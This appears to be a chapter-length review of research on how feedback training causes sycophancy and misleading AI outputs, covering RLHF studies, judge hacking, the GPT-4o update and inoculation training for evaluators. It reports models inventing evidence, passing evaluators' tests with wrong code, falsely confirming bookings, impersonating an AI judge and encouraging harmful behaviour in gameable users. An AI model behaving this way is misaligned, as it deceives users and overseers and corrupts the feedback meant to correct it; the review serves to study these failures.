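More comparisons can reduce modelling error, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

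√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which would take a developer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also implies that K should grow only about as fast as log M, since drifting further risks overoptimisation. In their experiments, as in Gao and colleagues', a large reward model supplied the choices and defined the truth, so the formula doesn't account for judging error.

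Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for getting feedback from written rules or AI models, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. The AI judges' bias towards sycophancy is a reason to doubt this, as is an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). In the experiment, Gemma, an open model from Google, judged outputs according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's judgements still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

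### From biased raters to a deceptive model

Raters' bias can't amplify a behaviour that the base model never produces. The formula for weak optimisation includes the factor p × (1 − p), where p is how often the base model agrees with the user. This factor is largest when the model agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is effectively protected from this amplification.

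That protection weakens as the optimisation pressure, β, increases. In the worked example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β) whatever the starting rate. A model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 3% of the time at β = 2 and 11% at β = 5. One that starts at 0.1% reaches 13% at β = 10. These figures assume ideal optimisation. In practice, training uses a limited number of sampled outputs and can't reward behaviour that never appears in them.

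The inference also fails if the model had the habit before raters influenced it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained models to released assistants. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer that the prompt suggested, and shifted more if the prompt attributed it to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models, but every later version did it.

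This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers rather than comparisons. In Tülu 3, a model whose developers published each training stage, preference training then made it less common. In OLMo 2, it became more common at every stage. The study used multiple-choice questions and mostly models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants might differ. But the study shows why a sycophantic assistant isn't proof of biased raters. The covariance theorem is consistent with all these results, because it describes only how preference training changes the model it starts from.

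Preference training can create sycophancy even when no one has preferred a sycophantic answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the training of OLMo 3, another open model. The model abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% of the time afterwards. Yet the researchers found no overt example of this behaviour in the preference data. Only 11 examples, 0.004% of the dataset, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not accept a false claim in any of them.

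The cause was how the developers had built about half the pairs in the data. They simply labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Training on the difference between the two models' answers also passed this tendency to the trained model, even though the individual answers looked harmless. When the researchers kept the answers from those pairs but swapped the labels, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels.

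In the theorem's terms, sycophancy covaried with the reward implied by the labels. But the evaluator was a rule that the bigger model's answer is better, so no rater had a chance to notice the problem. Even a perfect judge of individual answers might have approved most of these pairs.

More sycophancy doesn't always mean more functional deception, which requires that the behaviour exist because it misleads. A rater who knows that a user is wrong may still choose the answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder. Training would then make the model agree more, and its users might come away with false beliefs, but the rater's approval wouldn't have depended on being fooled, as it would if the rater had chosen the answer because it sounded true. A developer could separate these cases by giving some raters the correct answers before they choose. If the preference for agreement disappears,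 the raters had been misled, and if it remains, they had been rewarding agreement for its own sake.

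## Whether feedback training teaches models to mislead people

Researchers can test whether training teaches a model to mislead people by having people judge its outputs from before and after training, on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. A later reanalysis disputes what caused the results.

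### Judging outputs from before and after training

In the reading task, QuALITY, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

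The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, both based on Llama-2-7B. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare outputs from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as people's verdicts did with each other (0.63).

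The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
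|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of all outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong ones than before. The rate of these false positives rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary gives as percentages.

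Greater leniency can't explain all of this. With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of verdicts after training were wrong. About half of the answers were right, so someone who approved everything would have been wrong only about half the time.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

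Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But in the reading task, the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training made the arguments more convincing. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

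### What the misleading outputs looked like

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer. After training, the evidence it invented was more persuasive. In an argument about open-access journals, it made up statistics about economic benefits, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments supported one answer throughout, whereas before training they sometimes switched from one to the other. Any logical errors were also harder to spot.

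In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their tests. It contained fewer of the obvious mistakes they usually looked for first.

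Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that training on easy tests produces programs that pass other easy tests. Either way, the programs had become good at passing the kind of check people made.

A detection method that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance on these programs, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

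### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two problems in the code for the reading experiment. One was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

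The training code cut the model's input to 482 tokens, so the model was given only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the questions could still be answered from the shortened stories, and it rated about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. A model that guessed on those and answered the others correctly would be right only about 56–57% of the time. The model was already right about 52% of the time before training, so it had little room to improve except by becoming more persuasive.

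When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. Their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and changed the prompts. The new prompts required the model to reason before answering and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The proxy reward rose too, so the training no longer showed *reward hacking*, in which a model gains proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

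To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut it again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the model needed the full story to learn the task. But reward hacking didn't return, so the old model or the old prompts must also have contributed to the original hacking. This undercuts their statement that the missing text entirely explains it. They didn't test the effects of the model and the prompts separately.

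Chandna and colleagues' test for reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and the test could miss a model that did this. Only a new study with human evaluators could show whether the models in the reanalysis misled people, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot.

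They didn't fully repeat the programming experiment either. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The programming evidence is therefore stronger than the reading evidence, though it comes from only 10 evaluators.

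### What the dispute says about location

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document, so a reward model without the document imitates real supervision. They said they had never prompted, trained or directly rewarded the model to deceive people. They added that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

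The reply is partly right, since a paid rater with three minutes and a long document may well judge an argument mostly by how it sounds. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the whole story either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations. The reward model had neither the story nor the tool. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question.

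The paper disclosed part of this, though not clearly. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model being trained, which did see some of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained model still stands. The dispute is about why training produced such persuasive wrong answers and how often ordinary RLHF would do so. The reward model had to score arguments about a story it was never given, and more careful raters couldn't have corrected that. Someone who saw only the human results might instead blame RLHF itself or conclude that raters are too gullible.

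Much of the failure on the reading task probably lies in the evidence pipeline, which covers only what the evaluator sees, as the theory of partial observability would predict. The generator's shortened input is a separate fault. The two faults reinforced each other, because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't penalise an invented one. The persuasive arguments are not evidence that the model knew the truth and hid it.

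### AI judges that see the whole problem

Later experiments have tested the same mechanism with AI judges instead of people. They can show whether the problem persists when the evaluator has the full question, though they don't replicate the human study.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), feedback training taught a model to give misleading answers. The model answered school-level maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared. The wrong answers also became more convincing to most of the other AI judges Zhou tried, including some from different model families.

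The accuracy was so low because the answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge can't overestimate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible overestimate is smaller when a model is usually right. When Zhou allowed reasoning, starting accuracy rose to about 84% and the gap shrank to about 9 percentage points.

The judge had enough evidence to work out the answers itself. Even when its prompt told it to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2%. The same judge saw the same problem and answer in both cases, so this failure lay in how it judged.

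Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against several fixed AI judges, in 12 combinations. No combination gained more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on new problems, but the judges accepted more solutions in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. One accepted solution was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

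Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98–99% of wrong answers, while one from the same family with 7 billion accepted 47–54%. Rewarding true correctness raised the accuracy of the larger of the two trained models by about 5 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge's errors can't explain why the smaller model didn't improve.

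Accuracy can also fall as reward rises. This happened in the comparison runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained a model against a single AI judge. Some outputs used an authoritative tone or included comments that impersonated the judge.

### Models trained to satisfy users

In most cases, the reading model couldn't have known the right answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the generator has the facts in *Machine Bullshit*. They returned to the shopping chatbot that had learned to please simulated customers, and controlled what it knew about the feature a customer wanted. The customer could see only the price.

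| What the chatbot knew about the cheapest product | Claimed it had the feature before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is important because the chatbot had the correct information. The researchers also estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training seemed to do more to make the chatbot's claims depart from those beliefs than to confuse the beliefs themselves. Missing information made false claims more common, but the chatbot also made them when it had the correct information.

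*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to treat some users differently from others. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about failures, and the model learned to report bookings it had never made.

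In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful behaviour such as drug use. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and give proper advice to the others. The descriptions of the gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent, but the researchers found the same effect without such hints.

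Countermeasures had mixed results. A second AI model screened the training data and removed conversations it considered harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on general tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have underestimated the problem.

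All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but they don't measure how much of it real users give.

### The GPT-4o update

Feedback from real users contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

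According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have worsened the problem in some cases. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

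The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that feedback can mislead a developer about its own model, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clicks. The evidence also does not show how many users came away with false beliefs. Some may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it.

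Other data from deployed systems point the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that users tended to rate conversations with Claude favourably even when those conversations could disempower them. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Why users and raters reward different things

A model's input usually contains some information about the user who will give feedback, but none about the particular rater who will score its output. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes user feedback easier to exploit. Suppose that 2% of people reward encouragement of a harmful plan and 98% reward sound advice. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best policy is to give everyone sound advice, which pleases 98%. If it can, it can also please the other 2% by encouraging their harmful plans. With anonymous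 raters, training can exploit only weaknesses common enough to affect the average score. This protection disappears if raters talk to the model themselves, because they may reveal what they like.

Users also choose when to give feedback, whereas raters typically compare the outputs they receive. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots already in public use, describes several resulting biases. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot were exchanging thanks and compliments, so a model that predicted their clicks could learn to reward flattery. They tended to reward the final answer but not a useful clarifying question, so their feedback favoured long answers over questions. The proportion of positive clicks also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score an output by the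 type of activity rather than by its quality.

Williams and colleagues expected results with raters to understate the effects of user feedback, and cited the human study by Wen and colleagues in support. Carroll, a co-author of the Williams paper, later co-wrote the reanalysis that questions the Wen study. In it, Carroll and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that user feedback has already led models to do so in practice. They doubt that the reading and programming experiments show much about how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters.

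The two kinds of feedback also overlap in the study, because the general reward model was trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. Those users compared anonymous models on their own questions, so their preferences differ from both a paid rater's judgments and the feedback a user clicks during a long personal conversation.

*CharacterFlywheel* rejected predicted clicks as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but kept this form of user feedback as one of several scores for ranking sampled outputs.

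## Training evaluators: what inoculation research shows

If evaluators' mistakes help make AI outputs deceptive, one remedy is to teach evaluators to make fewer of them. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from research on misinformation, because psychologists have spent years training the public to resist false news. Their best-known method is *inoculation*, also called prebunking, which shows people weakened examples of misleading messages, or teaches them how such messages work, before they encounter real ones.

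The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which prepare the immune system for a virus by exposing it to a weakened version. McGuire was interested in beliefs so widely shared that people had hardly ever heard anyone attack them. Because people had never needed to defend these beliefs, a good argument could easily shake them. A weak attack that they could answer gave them practice for a strong one.

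Modern versions of inoculation usually combine a warning with a refutation. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes one such study, on climate change. The researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the climate, and gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation. Participants later saw the misinformation at full strength, and the preparation partly protected them.

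### Teaching claims or teaching techniques

The climate study prepared people for particular claims, so the researchers had to know those claims in advance. That is hard with news and harder with chatbots, which can produce a new false claim for every user. Much recent training therefore teaches people to recognize misleading techniques that recur across many claims.

In the browser game Bad News, people play someone who spreads misinformation and learn the methods by using them. Tech4Humanity Lab (2025), a research group at Virginia Tech, lists the game's six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, used five short videos instead.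 According to Context's *Prebunking how to build resilience against online misinformation*, these cover emotionally manipulative language, false dichotomies, incoherence, personal attacks and scapegoating. Watching a video takes less effort than playing a game, but viewers don't get to practise the techniques.

Technique training can in principle help with claims that nobody predicted, but unlike a refutation, it doesn't give people reasons to think a particular claim is false. True claims can use the same persuasive techniques as false ones. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional language might reject a charity's emotional appeal after an earthquake, even if the appeal is true.

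### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers disagree about whether technique training makes people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything. Studies that measure only belief in false content can't settle this. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, finds that inoculation reduced the perceived credibility of misleading content by about a third of a standard deviation in the short term, but general suspicion would have the same effect.

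*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports that inoculation made people believe misinformation less and true information more. This seems to rule out the possibility that inoculation just makes people more suspicious of everything. But Loughnan (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, lists serious errors in the meta-analysis. At least 11 of the studies behind the result for true information, with 41% of the statistical weight, did not measure belief in true information.

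Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Participants had rated true and fake news items before and after playing, and most of the studies had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games didn't make players better at telling them apart. Players rated all the news as more false, like the suspicious evaluator in the signal detection example. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do harm, since rejecting sound evidence about vaccines may be worse than believing 5G masts cause COVID-19.

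Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis uses the whole rating scale. On a seven-point scale, an analyst can first count only ratings of 7 as "true", then ratings of 6 and 7, and so on. Each cut-off gives the share of true items and the share of false items that a person accepts as true. Plotting one share against the other produces a curve. A person who becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, while a person who gets better at telling true from false moves to a higher one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

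Many studies use a simpler measure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Higham warns that this gap can grow just because people use the scale differently. Suppose someone rates every true headline 5 and every false one 4, and after training rates them 5 and 2. The gap has grown from 1 to 3, but the person could already tell the headlines apart perfectly.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither increased response bias.

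Both analyses separate discrimination from response bias, yet they disagree. Simchon and colleagues had far more data and fitted one statistical model to all the experiments, which could reveal an improvement too small to show up in five studies. This doesn't explain why only the smaller analysis found added suspicion. The two may also have measured slightly different skills. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham write about true and fake news, and Simchon and colleagues about reliable and unreliable news. If the unreliable items in a test openly use the techniques from the training, people can do better by spotting those techniques, without getting better at judging truth.

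In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as using false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more like them doesn't correct it. Stafford still became more inclined to think inoculation works, partly because the researchers preregistered their analysis and published their data and code. He also cites an independent experiment in which people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false, but it tested fact-checks and media-literacy tips, so it provides little evidence about games.

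A third analysis appears to support the critics, but it is much weaker evidence about inoculation than its total sample size suggests. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, finds that media-literacy training and inoculation made people more likely to call information false without making them better at telling true from false. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 participants in the main analysis had received inoculation. The extended analysis included 2,711, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback.

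Paying people for accuracy improved discrimination in that preprint without making them more suspicious. An employer could pay raters this way by mixing in outputs whose quality it already knows. But the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues also earned more for correct verdicts, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model's training.

Inoculation probably improves discrimination a little on the kinds of items researchers have tested, but the effect may be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued against climate action. It made no meaningful difference to their judgements of true statements, or of false ones that supported climate action.

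The harm done by extra suspicion depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers on news. In 203 of them, people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news, so the typical news reader is already slightly too suspicious. The evaluators in the Wen study had the opposite problem, approving most of the trained model's wrong answers in the reading task. Extra suspicion might have made them more accurate, even though it would make news readers less accurate.

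### How long the training lasts

Much of this evidence comes from tests soon after the training. Tang and Sergeeva (2025) argue in *Shots and Boosters* that the effects often fade without regular reinforcement. They propose that an AI tutor send short reminders, but they haven't tested the idea. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that follow-up sessions can extend the protection. Since those sessions targeted memory, forgetting is probably one reason the effects fade.

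In the supplement to the 30-experiment preprint, the inoculated group's lead over the control group in d′ shrank by about 0.22 between the test straight after training and the test four weeks later. But the control group's d′ rose by about 0.18 over the same period, so the inoculated group hardly got worse. The controls had mostly caught up, perhaps because they had practised on the test or because the later items were easier.

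When the effects of inoculation fade, a company can manage this in raters by scheduling refresher sessions as part of the job. It can't require users to attend them, and users may never come back after a single game or video.

### A briefing drawn from 214,646 claims

In most inoculation studies, the trainers chose which techniques to teach. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead took theirs from 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages. GPT-4o identified the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the results into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to occur with fabricated information and appeals to fear in all 15 of the most common languages.

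The researchers turned these patterns into a briefing on the 13 groups, how common each is, and which tend to occur together. The full version adds a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true.

That reminder matters because fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims on the researchers' list false and only 4% true, so the figures describe misinformation without comparing it to accurate information. Knowing that 65% of these claims appeal to authority helps people judge a new claim only if true claims do so less often. True claims can also appeal to authority, as when a doctor quotes a medical association.

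Guo and colleagues first tested the briefing on AI evaluators. GPT-4o-mini, answering as 50 simulated American adults, rated how believable 280 claims were on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o had written the 240 false claims, and the researchers had compiled the 40 true ones. All the claims concerned events after the evaluator's training data ended. Some runs replaced the briefing with an *accuracy prompt*, which asks the evaluator to consider whether a claim is accurate. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much more believable each model rated true claims than false ones.

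| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, all claims | Gemini 2.5 Flash, false claims it had no factual basis to judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Strategies without the reminder | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Strategies with the reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

Gemini did worse when briefed on the strategies without the reminder than with no briefing at all. Its average rating of true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones didn't fall. Critics of technique training predict this failure, and here one added instruction was enough to reverse it. With the full briefing, both models rated true claims as more believable and false ones as less believable.

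The reminder helped GPT-4o-mini less than the table suggests. It widened the gap from 1.61 to 2.06, but the AUC was about 0.82 with or without it, compared with 0.68 with no briefing. The model spread its ratings further apart without getting better at ranking true claims above false ones, which is the effect Higham warns about. Briefing it on the strategies did improve the ranking, but both strategy briefings also made the model name the strategies in a claim before rating the claim, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra analysis.

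The researchers then gave the same briefings to 749 American adults. Those who learned the strategies also practised on three claims and got feedback. Each person then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false.

The full briefing widened people's average gap by only 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which wasn't statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on topics people called unfamiliar (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar ones. The chance that a person rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%, but this was a secondary result that only just reached significance.

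Average belief in true claims was almost identical under all five briefings, between 5.08 and 5.09. This is the most encouraging finding because it suggests that warning people about manipulation doesn't have to make them distrust accurate information. Unlike Gemini, people showed no detectable loss of belief in true claims even without the reminder.

The gain on unfamiliar claims makes sense, because people who can't check the facts have to judge by the presentation. But the gain is modest and a little uncertain. The briefing came before people reported their familiarity with the claims, so it could have influenced their answers. About 15% of those assigned to learn the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. Briefed participants also named a taught strategy in their explanations for only 4.1% of false claims, compared with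 1.3% for those without a briefing.

The accuracy prompt did even less for people, with no significant effect overall or on unfamiliar claims. It doesn't teach anything, so it can only get people to use what they already know. Inoculation and accuracy prompts may work better together. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when people also got an accuracy prompt.

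### The same knowledge in an attacker's hands

A list of effective persuasion strategies could also help someone write better misinformation. To test this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims with varying amounts of knowledge about these strategies. On average, simulated evaluators without a briefing rated the believability of claims written without this knowledge at 2.68, and that of the most believable group at 2.94.

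The full briefing more than cancelled this advantage. Evaluators who received it rated that most believable group 0.32 points below the 2.68 that unbriefed evaluators gave the simplest claims. But the test contained no true claims, so the lower ratings could reflect either better judgement or greater suspicion. The researchers also didn't show these claims to people, because they thought it wrong to expose participants to so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods.

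More importantly, the attacker, GPT-4o, had access to the strategies but wrote its claims only once and got no feedback on which ones the briefed evaluators accepted. An attacker that could keep rewriting its claims until they got past a briefed evaluator would be a much harder test, and closer to what happens in RLHF.

### Training people to deal with AI

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer a person's doubts. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial meant to prepare people for this kind of persuasion. Participants act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose between two acceptable responses to earn a higher reward, as in RLHF. Along the way, they see how models can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

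Some of the 274 participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended certain hotels. The chatbots tailored their messages to each participant's demographic details.

People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the untrained people gave in, for example, about 37% of the trained people would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. The payments were also imaginary, though the researchers told participants to treat them as real.

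The tutorial made people less likely to agree to good requests as well as bad ones, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than untrained participants did, which hints at better judgement. But these comparisons leave out everyone who refused, and the study didn't measure whether people could tell true statements from false ones. The tutorial also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but the higher scores didn't account for people's resistance, so it isn't clear what they learned that helped.

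An AI could also teach evaluators. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge news headlines and images in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when the chatbot helped, but people didn't carry the skill over to new items. On the items they judged alone after the discussion, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

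The study can't establish whether the chatbot made people worse, because no group did the same tasks without one, and Rani and colleagues accept that people may simply have been tired by the end of a session. It does show that correcting people's answers doesn't necessarily teach them to judge. When people started with a wrong answer, they changed it after 81% of conversations. This improved accuracy only because the researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong. People who follow a chatbot's advice this readily could be misled just as easily.

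### When the model adapts to its evaluator

In nearly all of these experiments, the misleading material stays the same regardless of what people learn. But if a company trains its raters and then trains a model on their verdicts, the model changes in response. In a hypothetical case, untrained raters approve many wrong answers that sound confident or include a fake citation. The company then teaches the raters to ignore tone.

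| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | Untrained | Trained to ignore tone |
|---|---|---|
| Assured tone | 60% | 30% |
| Invented citation | 50% | 50% |

Suppose 80 of the model's 100 wrong answers use an assured tone and 20 use an invented citation. Untrained raters approve 58 and trained raters approve 34, so a test on fixed answers shows a drop of 24. But a model trained on the trained raters' verdicts gets more reward by inventing citations. If it puts one in every wrong answer, the trained raters approve 50, and the drop shrinks from 24 to 8. This is bias substitution, which can also happen when developers correct a reward model.

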